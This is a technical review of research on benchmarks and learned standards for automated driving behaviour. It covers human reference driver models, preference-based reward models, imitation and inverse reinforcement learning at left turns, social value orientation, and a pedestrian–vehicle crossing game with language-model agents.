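In one simulated run, the driver is following another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 s behind, when the car in front brakes. For 0.6 s the driver can't tell, because the image of the car ahead isn't yet growing fast enough to notice. Surprise about the current plan then builds up for another 0.6 s until it reaches a threshold and triggers a new plan. Moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2 s, so the driver's own car starts to slow 1.4 s after the car in front began braking.

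Simulated drivers also expect others to obey the rules. The model assigns a higher probability to paths on which another car stays in its lane or yields, until that car breaks the rule. Schumann and colleagues wrote these norms by hand for each scenario and also adjusted the model's parameters by hand.

Recordings of driving contain few emergencies, and a network trained on them can copy drivers poorly even in normal traffic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested one learned driver model on 3,279 human lane changes on highways. After training on each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases when it was tested in the same conditions.

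Schumann and colleagues tuned their model on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that swerves into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on an intersection conflict it had not been tuned for. In a Canadian driving simulator, people drove towards a green light while a car from the right turned right on red into their lane. The comparison used 26 human responses and 96 model runs for each of two versions. Schumann and colleagues report that, across the simulator studies, the model closely reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose.

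A test on an unseen scenario is much stronger evidence than another fit to the tuning data. But this test was small and covered only one kind of conflict, and in one version of the oncoming-car scenario, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

A harder problem with using such a model as a standard is that data on ordinary drivers can't determine how much better than ordinary the standard should be. When the oncoming car headed straight for them at a shallow angle, most people in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. That makes it a faithful model of the participants, but Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, and a self-driving car could crash often in this scenario and still match it. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many possible plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%,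 so somebody has to choose which setting to use for the benchmark.

### Two reference drivers in UN rules

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, already contains two reference driver models. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the European Commission's research service, these models separate the crashes an automated car should prevent from those it can't be expected to prevent.

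Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) checked both models against real drivers in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They took 38 near-crashes from American roads in which a slower car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They replaced the driver's braking in each recording with each model's response and compared the results.

The regulation's "competent and careful" model starts to detect a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 s and brakes hard only if a collision is less than 2 s away. It generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events.

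A small difference in the delay can decide whether the reference driver crashes. Suppose it is 20 m behind the other car and closing at 10 m/s when that car strays. During the 1.15 s wait, the gap shrinks to 8.5 m. The reference driver needs about 9.5 m to slow to the other car's speed, so it crashes. With a 1 s wait, it would have had 10 m and avoided the collision.

The regulation's other model uses fuzzy logic. It grades danger on a scale instead of applying a single cut-off, and brakes in proportion to the danger. It braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is less competent than its name implies and that the fuzzy-logic model is too careful.

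The three crashes are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. The sample included only near-crashes, so the human drivers had avoided a crash in every event, and no model could do better on that count. Even a typical human driver might not avoid a crash in all 38 events. The braking times are better evidence, because the model could have braked either earlier or later than the drivers.

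If the reference driver used as a benchmark brakes late, a self-driving car can meet the benchmark and still have crashes that an attentive person would have avoided. A reference driver that brakes at every slight swerve by another car could lead developers to build cars that slow down for no visible reason, which surprises the driver behind. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing reference models against near-crashes in every type of scenario they are meant to cover, and adding a component that reflects how urgent the situation is.

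Testing a reference driver on left turns would also need a simulation in which the other car reacts. In the UN comparison, the car that cut in followed its recorded path whatever the reference driver did, and in the tests of ReD the other car didn't respond either. This is reasonable for the last second or two before a crash, but in a left turn the oncoming driver responds to the turning car.

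## Can the standard be learned from people's judgements of driving?

A developer can find out whether people approve of what a car did by showing them two ways of handling the same scene, recording which one they prefer, and training a reward model to reproduce their choices. Neither a surprise score nor a reference driver model measures this approval. Researchers call the method preference learning, and chatbot developers also use it.

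### From choices to a score

Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal rewards predict an even split. A reward difference of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring clip, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%.

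Suppose raters watch two clips of the left turn with no arrow. In one, the car waits behind the line, and in the other it creeps forward and finishes on amber. If 73 of 100 raters prefer creeping, the best fit gives creeping a reward 1 higher than waiting. The reward model calculates R from features of the clip, such as the delay and the distance to the pedestrian. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score turns that no rater has seen.

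With only two candidates, this is the same formula that Aurora fits to its expert drivers' choices. Those choices show what the drivers did in traffic, whereas raters can be asked what the car should have done.

The rewards are only relative. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a high reward doesn't mean that a manoeuvre was acceptable. If raters compare a turn that hits a pedestrian with one that barely misses, the near miss gets the higher reward. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that comparing whole clips also doesn't determine the reward at each moment. If a car hesitates for too long and then turns neatly, the model may give the hesitation a high reward. They therefore penalise rewards that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next. This makes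 the rewards smoother but not necessarily correct.

### Could a readable model match the crowd?

An early test came from the self-driving company Motional. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) created 92 simulated traffic scenes with several ways of driving through each. They recruited 65 annotators online, all of whom had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. The annotators watched pairs of videos and picked the one with the more reasonable driving, making 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

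Experts who hadn't seen these judgements wrote a rulebook of 14 rules, with not hitting pedestrians at the top. Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with models trained on the judgements. One of these was a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees and is hard for a person to interpret. All the models received the same input: how badly each drive had violated each rule.

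The random forest matched the crowd's judgement on 82.3% of pairs. The rulebook matched it on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. It couldn't rank 118 pairs, mostly because it had no priority between leaving room on the left and leaving room on the right. With a small decision tree deciding those, the rulebook and tree together matched the crowd on 78.4% of all pairs. The median annotator agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

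The unreadable model did about four percentage points better than the readable one. Because both used the same 14 rules, that gap measures only what is lost by combining the rules in a readable way. A network trained on the full scene might learn things that none of the rules covers, but the study didn't include one.

The table groups the results by how much the annotators agreed. The last two columns give the share of pairs on which each model matched the crowd.

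| Annotators in the majority | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

The gap is widest, at about seven points, on pairs where most annotators agreed. Many of the rulebook's extra errors were therefore in cases where people had a clear preference. In one pair, the first drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second, but the rulebook's strict priority order ranks the first higher.

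A developer can correct errors like this without using a model that people can't read. Helou and colleagues propose ignoring a breach of a higher-priority rule if it is small enough, and learning the cut-off from people's judgements. The judgements also suggested that the rule about keeping clear of pedestrians on the pavement was too strict, and that the rulebook needed rules for yielding at crossings.

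A learned criterion can also be readable. Another of the trained models was a weighted sum of the rule violations, in effect a Bradley–Terry reward model with one learned weight per rule. It matched the crowd's judgement on 79.1% of pairs, about as often as the rulebook did.

Accuracy also doesn't show how serious an error is. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranked the drive that hit the vehicle higher, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred it, but the random forest and the weighted sum both ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian as more reasonable. Accuracy counts this as one error, the same as a mistake about lane position. With the weighted sum, an engineer could at least look up the weight on hitting pedestrians and see that it was too small.

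The study was entirely in simulation and included no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. It therefore supports using readable models on simple streets, but it didn't test them on a left turn at a signal.

### Training a car on feedback

Newer projects use people's feedback to change how the car drives. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out to give a model a particular driving style. Some of the team work at the carmaker Li Auto. A model trained on ordinary driving tends to copy the most common behaviour, such as staying behind a slow cyclist. The team used moments when human drivers took over from the automated system, for example because it was too cautious, to find 4,489 clips of driving that they labelled aggressive.

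For each scene, the model generated eight possible paths. A program gave higher rewards to paths closer to what the human driver had done, and training made the paths with above-average rewards more likely. This is a loose use of "human feedback", because the reward didn't use people's comparisons. A small extra term in the training kept the model from losing its ability to drive normally.

Five professional annotators compared the models' paths in 199 clips without knowing which model had produced which. They judged that the tuned model matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for a model that had only been trained further on the same clips. Both figures make the models look better than they are, because ties count in their favour. An unchanged model would score 100%. The researchers had also hand-picked clips in which the original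 model was far from the desired style.

The clips came from real roads, but Li and colleagues report no road test. Their annotators judged whether a path fitted a style, not whether it was acceptable. When the tuned model used the oncoming lane to overtake cyclists or pedestrians, this counted as an improvement, although nobody asked the people being overtaken for their view.

One overall preference can also mix up speed and safety. A rater who picks a brisk left turn over a slow one may have thought it safe, or risky but worth the time saved. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) separate the two judgements by asking people which of two clips does the task better and whether each clip is safe. Their method, PRESA, then trains a policy directly, without a reward model, to fit the task preferences while matching the safety labels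 to a set standard.

Real people provided the labels for a simulated intersection, and human evaluators later judged drives from each method without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 87% of PRESA's drives safe, compared with 80% for a policy trained on overall preferences and 70% for an older method with separate models for reward and cost. PRESA also did slightly better at completing the task.

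The idea is sensible, but the test was very small. Gong and colleagues used ten drives per method for each of three training runs. If that makes 30 drives per method, the gap between 87% and 80% is two drives. PRESA's safety requirement applies to an average over the labelled clips, so an individual turn can still be dangerous. Evaluators still judged about one drive in eight unsafe. A car on a public road would also need a separate check.

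In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a crash and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 such scenarios as lists of numbers, and two raters from a college population compared possible responses. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on those comparisons, then checked how often the resulting policy chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians.

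It did so in only 42.5% of test scenarios. Without the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and a reluctance to swerve, and that the policy learned ethics as people practise it.

Two raters are far too few to support that conclusion, as the researchers largely concede in their limitations section. The trained policy swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A dislike of swerving would not explain this difference. The researchers also report signs that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the ratings, which is a simpler explanation. No vehicle drove in these tests, even in simulation. The experiment mainly illustrates that a reward model learns whatever its raters reward, including their mistakes.

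### Rated scenes from real roads

Waymo has published a dataset in which experts rated possible manoeuvres in real traffic. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 recorded segments of unusual driving, many at intersections. For a chosen moment in a segment, the experts scored three possible paths for the next five seconds on a scale from 0 to 10. The public ratings cover the 479 segments set aside for validation.

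The usual test for a planner measures how far its path lies from the recorded driver's path. If the driver crept 6 m into the intersection and the planner would have waited at the line, the test penalises the planner even if experts would have given both choices 8 out of 10. Waymo's measure instead checks how closely the planned path matches the paths that experts rated.

Scores out of 10 can show that two options are both bad, which paired comparisons can't. But one expert's 7 may be another's 5, a problem that comparisons avoid. Waymo made sure that at least one path in every rated scene scored above 6, so the ratings include no scene in which every option is poor. The traffic is real, but the measure scores a planned path without anyone driving it.

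### Scoring a manoeuvre against stated reasons

A developer can also write down the reasons that people would give for or against a manoeuvre, and score each candidate against them. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, do this with a formula that, for three people with one reason each, becomes

S = B(w) · (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

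Each F runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the path satisfies one person's reason. The weights w add up to 1 and set how much each person counts. B is a penalty for uneven weights, equal to 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any person's weight is 0.

With invented scores, the left turn might look like this:

| | Wait behind the line | Creep forward |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker: obey the written rule | 1.0 | 0.5 |
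| Driver behind: avoid delay | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrian: keep the crossing clear | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum if the driver behind has 0.4 and the others 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A small change in the weights reverses the choice, but anyone can see which change did it and argue about it.

Suryana and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated version of the cyclist case from the expert interviews, where overtaking means crossing double yellow lines. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough room and doesn't want a car following for long. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

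Real cyclists might well reject that ranking, since those in the Bristol focus groups complained that drivers already left too little room. Because the formula is readable, people can see where it might be wrong. A wider gap takes the car further into the oncoming lane, which lowers the policymaker's score. That score falls gradually, to about 0.82 for a car 1 m over the line, whereas a police officer may consider only whether the car has crossed it. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

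The penalty B protects the cyclist less than it appears to. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every candidate's score by the same number and can't change which candidate is chosen. A cyclist with a weight of 0.01 would still have almost no influence on the choice.

No members of the public took part in this test. The researchers chose the reasons, formulas and weights themselves, so the test demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about what people want. The weights could be learned from people's preferences, much as they were in the Reasonable Crowd study, which used a weighted sum with one weight for each rule.

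Raters can also explain their preferences. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot's routes and asked raters to explain each choice with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their network learned to predict both the choices and the tags. When they added the learned reward to the ordinary task reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, up from 67.5%.

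The baseline in that comparison used no human feedback, so the improvement doesn't show that the tags helped. The tags also don't fully explain the score, because the network produces the two as separate outputs. It could correctly predict "safe clearance" while basing its score mostly on speed.

### Watching a car and being in its way

People who rate driving from a video are in no danger themselves, so they may approve of a car that stops 2 m short of a pedestrian even if it frightens the pedestrian. Helou and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge comfort and speed from a simulation, and their videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. Their annotators also had to be experienced drivers, so the results provide little evidence about how people who only walk or cycle would judge the driving.

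Developers can give raters a more realistic view by showing the turn from the kerb or in a headset. Takeovers like those Li and colleagues used come from people who were in the car and felt it hesitate. Pedestrians can't take over, but a developer could check on real streets whether they stop or step back when a car makes a turn that raters liked.

Raters who misread a video will mislabel it. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels in four simulated tasks with balls and drones by flipping some of the safety labels at random. With 10% flipped, measured unsafe behaviour stayed within the safe limit on average in all four tasks. With 30% flipped, it exceeded the limit in two.

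But raters can see the pedestrian, the oncoming driver and the queue all at once, and they have nothing to gain from the result. This makes them better placed than the people in the scene to judge what the car should do, though less able to judge how frightening the encounter was.

### When raters disagree

If 60 of 100 raters prefer creeping and 40 prefer waiting, the Bradley–Terry model gives creeping a reward higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The result is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards creeping, or 60 drivers strongly want the car to creep and 40 pedestrians strongly object. In the second case, 0.41 describes neither group's preference. A car that always takes the option with the higher reward will creep every time, despite the pedestrians' objections, while one that creeps on 60% of turns will be hard to predict.

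In the Reasonable Crowd study, annotators split 60/40 or closer on about 11% of pairs, while on 45% of pairs more than 90% of them agreed. Pooling their judgements therefore does little harm in many scenes but a good deal in some. Chance also affects the close splits. With 24 judgements per pair, a 60/40 result is only about one standard error from an even split, so a developer would need more judgements on the contested pairs to know whether people really disagree.

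The size of the reward difference can help find those pairs. Although the models in that study were trained only on the majority verdict, their confidence was higher where annotators agreed more, with a correlation of 0.73 for the random forest and 0.66 for the weighted sum. A developer could use the learned score only when the difference is large, and follow the written rule otherwise. This would catch most even splits, but it can't show whether people barely care about the choice or strongly disagree about it.

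To detect disagreement between groups of road users, the developer could train separate reward models for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If the reward for creeping is 3 higher than for waiting in the drivers' model and 3 lower in the pedestrians' model, the two groups disagree about creeping. The formula from Suryana and colleagues would then let others see how much weight each group is given.

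### Near-misses that raters rarely see

Waymo's software searched about 6.4 million miles of logs and picked out 0.1% as unusual. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. At that rate, a rater who watched 10,000 random clips would see about three such scenes. A reward model trained on random clips would therefore learn a lot about delay and comfort but little about situations where a bad choice could injure someone.

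Researchers can look for rare scenes deliberately, as Xu and colleagues did, or build them in simulation. Raters should also see bad driving, because a policy can learn something even from a comparison of two unsafe clips. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred clip was unsafe, including pairs in which both were, the average cost across eight simulated robot tasks rose from 0.81 to 1.77, above the safe limit of 1.

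It is harder to show raters what a bad choice would have led to. A recording shows only one path, so if the car waited, a rater has to imagine whether the oncoming driver would have braked for a turn. In the Reasonable Crowd videos, other road users never reacted to the car, so a turn that a real driver would have slowed for could end in a crash. A simulator with drivers who react would help, but any mistake in how they react would affect the ratings.

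More examples may not be enough. About 14% of the pairs in that study contained a collision, and the random forest still ranked hitting the pedestrian above the alternative in one of them. Helou and colleagues suggest combining a strict priority order with a more flexible learned model. At the left turn, that could mean ruling out any manoeuvre likely to hit someone before scoring the rest.

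## Is it enough to train a car to drive as people do?

A developer can also skip the ratings and train a car's policy on recordings of people driving, hoping that a car that drives like people will fit in with them. The policy can copy what drivers did or maximise a reward inferred from their choices. The developer can also set how much weight the car gives to other people's delay, or reward it for moving as nearby road users predict.

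### Copying the recordings

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each example pairs a scene with what the driver did next, and training adjusts a network to bring its output as close as possible to the driver's action. Engineers don't have to write a rule for the left turn, and the network can pick up habits they didn't think to list, such as how far local drivers creep forward.

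Problems start when drivers do different things in the same scene. Suppose half the recorded drivers speed up by 3 m/s to take a gap, and the other half slow down by 3 m/s to wait. If training minimises the squared error, the best single answer is no change in speed, because its average squared error is 9, compared with 18 for either real choice. The car then continues at a speed that none of the drivers chose, too slow to clear the gap and too fast to wait.

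In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a network that avoids this. It first chooses whether the car should speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and then calculates the size of any change.

Small errors can also add up. If the car creeps 2 m further than any recorded driver did, it has no example to copy, and its next error may be larger. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets on the road.

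Even a perfect copy would have the faults of the drivers in the recordings but, as Reed and colleagues object, none of their reasons.

### Inferring a reward from left turns

A developer can instead infer the reward behind the drivers' choices, as Aurora does for its trucks with a maximum-entropy method. *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to unprotected left turns.

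The recordings come from a drone above an intersection in Tianjin, China, where left-turning and oncoming cars have a green light at the same time. In the 268 encounters selected from them, each between one turning car and one oncoming car, the turning driver went first 136 times and yielded 132 times.

The two groups moved differently well before the paths crossed. Drivers who went first began to steer and drift sideways before the stop line, then turned directly across. Drivers who yielded drove straight into the intersection and turned only later.

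Liu and colleagues built this difference into their planner. Once the planner has a decision to go or to yield, it generates a few hundred smooth paths that end where drivers who made that decision tended to be. It discards any path that comes too close to the other car, and scores the rest with a weighted sum:

R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + θ₄f₄

The features f measure how far the car falls short of its target speed, how jerky the ride is, how far apart in time the two cars reach the point where their paths cross, and how the turning car's sideways position changes that time gap. The weights θ come from the recordings. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, each training step changes a weight in proportion to

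(average of f in the human paths) − (average of f in the paths the model favours).

If human drivers leave 4 s between the two cars on average and the model's most probable paths leave 3 s, training raises the weight on the time gap, which makes paths with longer gaps more probable. The weight stops changing when the two averages roughly match.

The table compares this planner with one that also learned its weights from the recordings but had no restriction on where its paths could end.

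| | With the restriction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate paths, on average | 273 | 581 |
| Computing time | 0.079 s | 0.134 s |
| Distance from the human's final position, going first | 0.39 m | 0.45 m |
| Distance from the human's final position, yielding | 0.26 m | 0.57 m |

The published formula for distance appears to count only the closest of several probable paths, which would make both planners look better than they are. The comparison between them is still informative. Both learned from the same drivers, so the improvement came from the researchers noticing and writing down that drivers who yield turn in two stages.

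Fourteen people then drove straight towards the turning car in a simulator, for 20 encounters each. Their median rating for how clearly the car showed its intention was 5 out of 5, compared with 3 for a planner without the restriction. When it was unclear who had priority, the medians were 4 and 3, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Drivers in Tianjin kept their cars straight when they were going to yield. If a car follows the advice to wait in the intersection with its wheels straight, an oncoming driver may therefore expect it to yield. It will yield until the light turns amber and it starts its turn.

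The planner has not learned to decide whether to go. In the tests on recordings, it received the human driver's decision, and in the simulator a separate decision tree made that decision. The left turn with no arrow is difficult mainly because the driver has to decide whether to go. The learned reward also has no term for a pedestrian on the far side or for what the law requires.

### Weighing other people's delay

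Social value orientation is an angle that states how much weight a road user gives to another's outcome against their own. The idea comes from psychology. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, write the value of a manoeuvre as

V = A·cos φ + B·sin φ,

where A is the car's own outcome, B is the other road user's and φ is the angle. At 0° only the car's outcome counts, at 45° the two count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts.

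Suppose taking the next gap would save the self-driving car 6 s and delay the oncoming driver by 3 s. Going is then worth 6 cos φ − 3 sin φ, which stays above zero until the angle reaches about 63°, so a car set to 45° goes. Its developer could defend this as giving both vehicles' time equal weight, but the oncoming driver has priority, and the formula has no term for priority.

Someone has to choose the angle. Tong and colleagues take it from recordings of human drivers, which means calculating it from how cars move. They define each driver's outcome as speed divided by distance to the point where the paths cross. That is the same as 1 divided by the time the car would need to get there, so the angle simplifies to

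φ = arctan( own arrival time / other's arrival time ).

If the self-driving car is 10 m from the crossing point at 2 m/s, it needs 5 s to get there. An oncoming car 39 m away at 13 m/s needs 3 s, so the self-driving car's angle is 59°. If the self-driving car speeds up to 5 m/s, it needs only 2 s and its angle falls to 34°.

An angle calculated this way shows which car is on course to arrive first, which is a poor guide to how considerate anyone is. At 45°, the value Tong and colleagues label cooperative, the two cars would reach the crossing point at the same time if neither changed speed. A stopped car scores 90°, the most altruistic value, whether it is letting another car pass or has stalled in an ambulance's path.

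Tong and colleagues then train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy loses reward when its angle differs from the human driver's at the same moment in the recording, when it takes a different amount of time to finish than the driver did, and when it collides. They report that it reproduced human driving more accurately than behaviour cloning did. The test covers only two vehicles on fixed routes, and the policy controls only acceleration. The policy also still learns to imitate a summary of the human's driving, so if the recorded driver forced an oncoming car to brake, it gets the most reward by doing the same.

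A car can also use the angle to estimate how considerate another driver is and plan around that. In *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, Cole (2026) objects that the car would have to keep an estimate for every nearby road user from noisy sensor data. Cole also doubts that people have a stable angle during a few tense seconds at an intersection.

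### Rewarding a car for moving as its neighbours predict

Cole works with expectation alignment (ELIGN), a reward for doing what nearby road users would predict. Other researchers developed it for agents in simple simulated worlds. Cole's version for driving is

r = −(1/n) Σ E( o′ⱼ, f(oⱼ, a) ).

The sum runs over the car's n neighbours. For neighbour j, oⱼ describes the current situation between the two vehicles, a is the car's planned path, f is a model that predicts the situation a moment later, and o′ⱼ is the actual situation at that later moment. E is the mean squared error over four numbers: how far ahead the neighbour is, how far to the side it is, the straight-line distance to it, and the difference in heading.

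Suppose the model predicts that an oncoming car will be 30 m ahead at the next step, but the distance is 28 m because the self-driving car lurched forward. Two of the four numbers are wrong by 2 m, so the error is (4 + 4)/4 = 2 and the reward is −2. A smooth start that the model had predicted exactly would earn a reward of 0.

Cole wanted to use this reward to break the deadlock between four cars that reach an intersection together. A car rewarded for predictability should commit early and smoothly, so the others can yield with confidence.

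The reward probably would not have this effect on its own. Four stationary cars are extremely easy to predict, so all four could earn close to the maximum of zero by waiting forever. The incentive to move has to come from another part of the reward, such as a term for progress. Cole acknowledges that too much weight on the social term could produce a car that always yields.

The prediction model also has information that no neighbour has. It receives the car's planned path and, in the version Cole built, the steering and throttle commands. A model that has the steering command can easily predict a sudden left turn that still startles the oncoming driver. A surprise score based on what that driver could have seen avoids this flaw.

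Cole trained the prediction model on 21 simulated drives. In that data, the car travels at 12 to 14 m/s and never comes within 44 m of another vehicle, whereas cars in a deadlock are barely moving and a few metres apart. In a check on one drive, the reward averaged about −0.2 per step, but one step had a reward of −33.8 when the other vehicle was up to 179 m away, much too far for anyone to be negotiating.

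The thesis gives no deadlock rate, and its abstract describes the benchmark results as pending. The last chapter claims fewer collisions than the original driving model, but also states that the training loop does not yet update that model. The idea may be sound, but the thesis gives no evidence that it gets four cars moving.

### A crossing game for two

Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiment at Tsinghua University in Beijing is the best test of whether imitation is enough. They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing point. Players used two keys to speed up or slow down and could not steer. Three people at a time took part, along with a computer-controlled player, and nobody knew who their opponent was. This produced 3,456 rounds between two humans, lasting about 6 s on average.

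Both players started each round with 50 points. They lost about 17 points for each second they spent speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 were gone. The first to cross earned another 50. After a collision, the vehicle's player scored −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

Suppose the vehicle and the pedestrian are on course to arrive at the same time. If the vehicle speeds up for 1 s and the pedestrian holds a steady speed, they score 83 and 50 points, for a combined 133. If the pedestrian also speeds up for 1 s and then has to brake for 1 s, the combined score is only 100. The players therefore do best together when they settle early who goes first.

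Yang and colleagues sorted the rounds by combined score and by who crossed first, and put collisions in a separate group. They then looked for what distinguished good rounds from bad ones and found three principles.

#### A predictable outcome

In good rounds, it soon became clear who would go first. To measure this, Yang and colleagues trained a network on the human rounds to read the last second of movement and give probabilities for three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or a collision. The uncertainty at each moment is the entropy,

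h = −Σ p·log₂ p.

Entropy, h, measures how uncertain the outcome still is, whereas surprise is calculated after a movement has happened. If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is 1.58 bits. If one has a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, h is 0.57 bits. When h was added up over each round, a total of 5.27 separated the best rounds from the rest. A round reaches that total after 3.3 s with all three outcomes equally likely.

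#### Complementary priorities

When the two players coordinated well, one pressed on while the other gave way. Yang and colleagues measured each player's social value orientation as an angle, and found that the two angles added up to about 90° in these rounds. The sum was below 90° when both players raced and above 90° when both held back.

Tong and colleagues' formula couldn't show this, because it makes two road users' angles always add up to 90°. Yang and colleagues' formula also includes each road user's current speed. The other terms cancel out when the two angles are added, so the sum is 90° exactly when the two current speeds, adjusted for the vehicle being faster, average out to the typical human speed. Two road users heading for a collision at typical speeds would also score 90°. This measure can therefore detect a race or a standoff, but it can't confirm that the road users have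 agreed who goes first.

#### Awareness of who has the advantage

Yang and colleagues counted how often the vehicle crossed first from each of nine starting positions and speeds. The player who started closer or faster usually went first. Even with an equal start, the vehicle was more likely to go first. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision.

This last pattern is an empirical expectation and would make a bad rule for a car. Pedestrians often give way to vehicles because they have more to lose, but drivers turning left must yield to a pedestrian on the crossing. Yet Yang and colleagues wrote instructions that let a vehicle be more assertive and direct a pedestrian to be more yielding. A policy that imitated these rounds would probably learn the same bias, but a developer can see and remove the bias if it is in a written principle.

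### Telling an agent the principles

Yang and colleagues put the principles into instructions for five small, fast language models. They compared these instructions with three other sets. One only explained the game, another also had the model predict the opponent's next movement before choosing its own, and the last gave avoiding a collision priority over crossing first.

In an initial test, each model took over from a human player at 6,924 recorded moments and controlled the speed for 2 s, while the opponent followed the recording. When given only an explanation of the game, three of the five models raised the estimated chance of a collision without improving their chance of going first. When given the principles, the same three had a lower collision risk than the human players and went first about as often.

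Language models are too slow to play a live round, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy the decisions of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each set of instructions, a step called distillation. Another 24 people then played 72 rounds each against the networks, without being told that every opponent was a program.

The table shows the average combined score of the network and its human opponent, calculated from the ratios that Yang and colleagues report. The score for pairs of humans in the original experiment is set at 100.

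| Instructions behind the network | Combined score |
|---|---|
| The three principles | 143 |
| Avoid a collision above all | about 128 |
| Predict the opponent first | about 95 |
| Explanation of the game only | about 36 |

The network based on the principles scored nearly four times as much as the one based on the explanation alone, and 43% more than human pairs. Its human opponents averaged 68 points, more than the opponents of any other network, so it didn't score well by making them do worse.

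But the fourfold gain mostly reflects how badly the baseline played. A simple instruction to put safety first was enough to beat human pairs by about 28%. The principles still added another 12% to that, and in the recorded moments the safety instruction made the models less likely to go first.

The margin over humans also depends on the scoring. A collision gives the pair −250 points, so a few collisions lower the average sharply. Human pairs averaged about 83 points. If their rounds without a collision averaged 115, one collision in every 11 or 12 rounds would be enough to lower the average to 83. The result could therefore come largely from fewer collisions in a game where people crashed far more often than they do on real streets. The human players also had little reason to maximise the combined score, because their pay depended on how their own points ranked against other players'.

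### Why the imitators did worse

To test whether recordings alone would have been enough, Yang and colleagues trained four more networks to imitate the human players. One learned from all the rounds, another from those without collisions, a third from rounds in the top two levels of combined score, and the last from rounds in the top level only. These four and the four distilled networks then played each other, with 1,000 rounds for each pairing and each assignment of roles.

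None of the imitators matched the network based on the principles. The one trained only on the best rounds did worst of the four. Yang and colleagues explain that its training data never showed a player recovering from a bad start. In the best rounds, one player speeds up and the other holds steady, so there are few examples of what to do when both have sped up. A car trained only on smooth left turns would have the same gap. Its training data might not include a driver who had crept too far and had to let an oncoming car squeeze past.

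This is a useful warning for developers, who might reasonably assume that better examples make a better driver. However, keeping only the best rounds also leaves fewer examples, which could partly explain the lower score.

Yang and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination. The imitators played only against other programs, so nobody knows how they would have done with people. They were also small networks of one design, and a larger one with more data might do better.

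The winner also had information that the models with other instructions lacked. Its language model received live values for the entropy and the two players' angles, and early in each round its instructions included whether it had the advantage and what to do about it. Some of the gain may have come from this extra information rather than from the principles.

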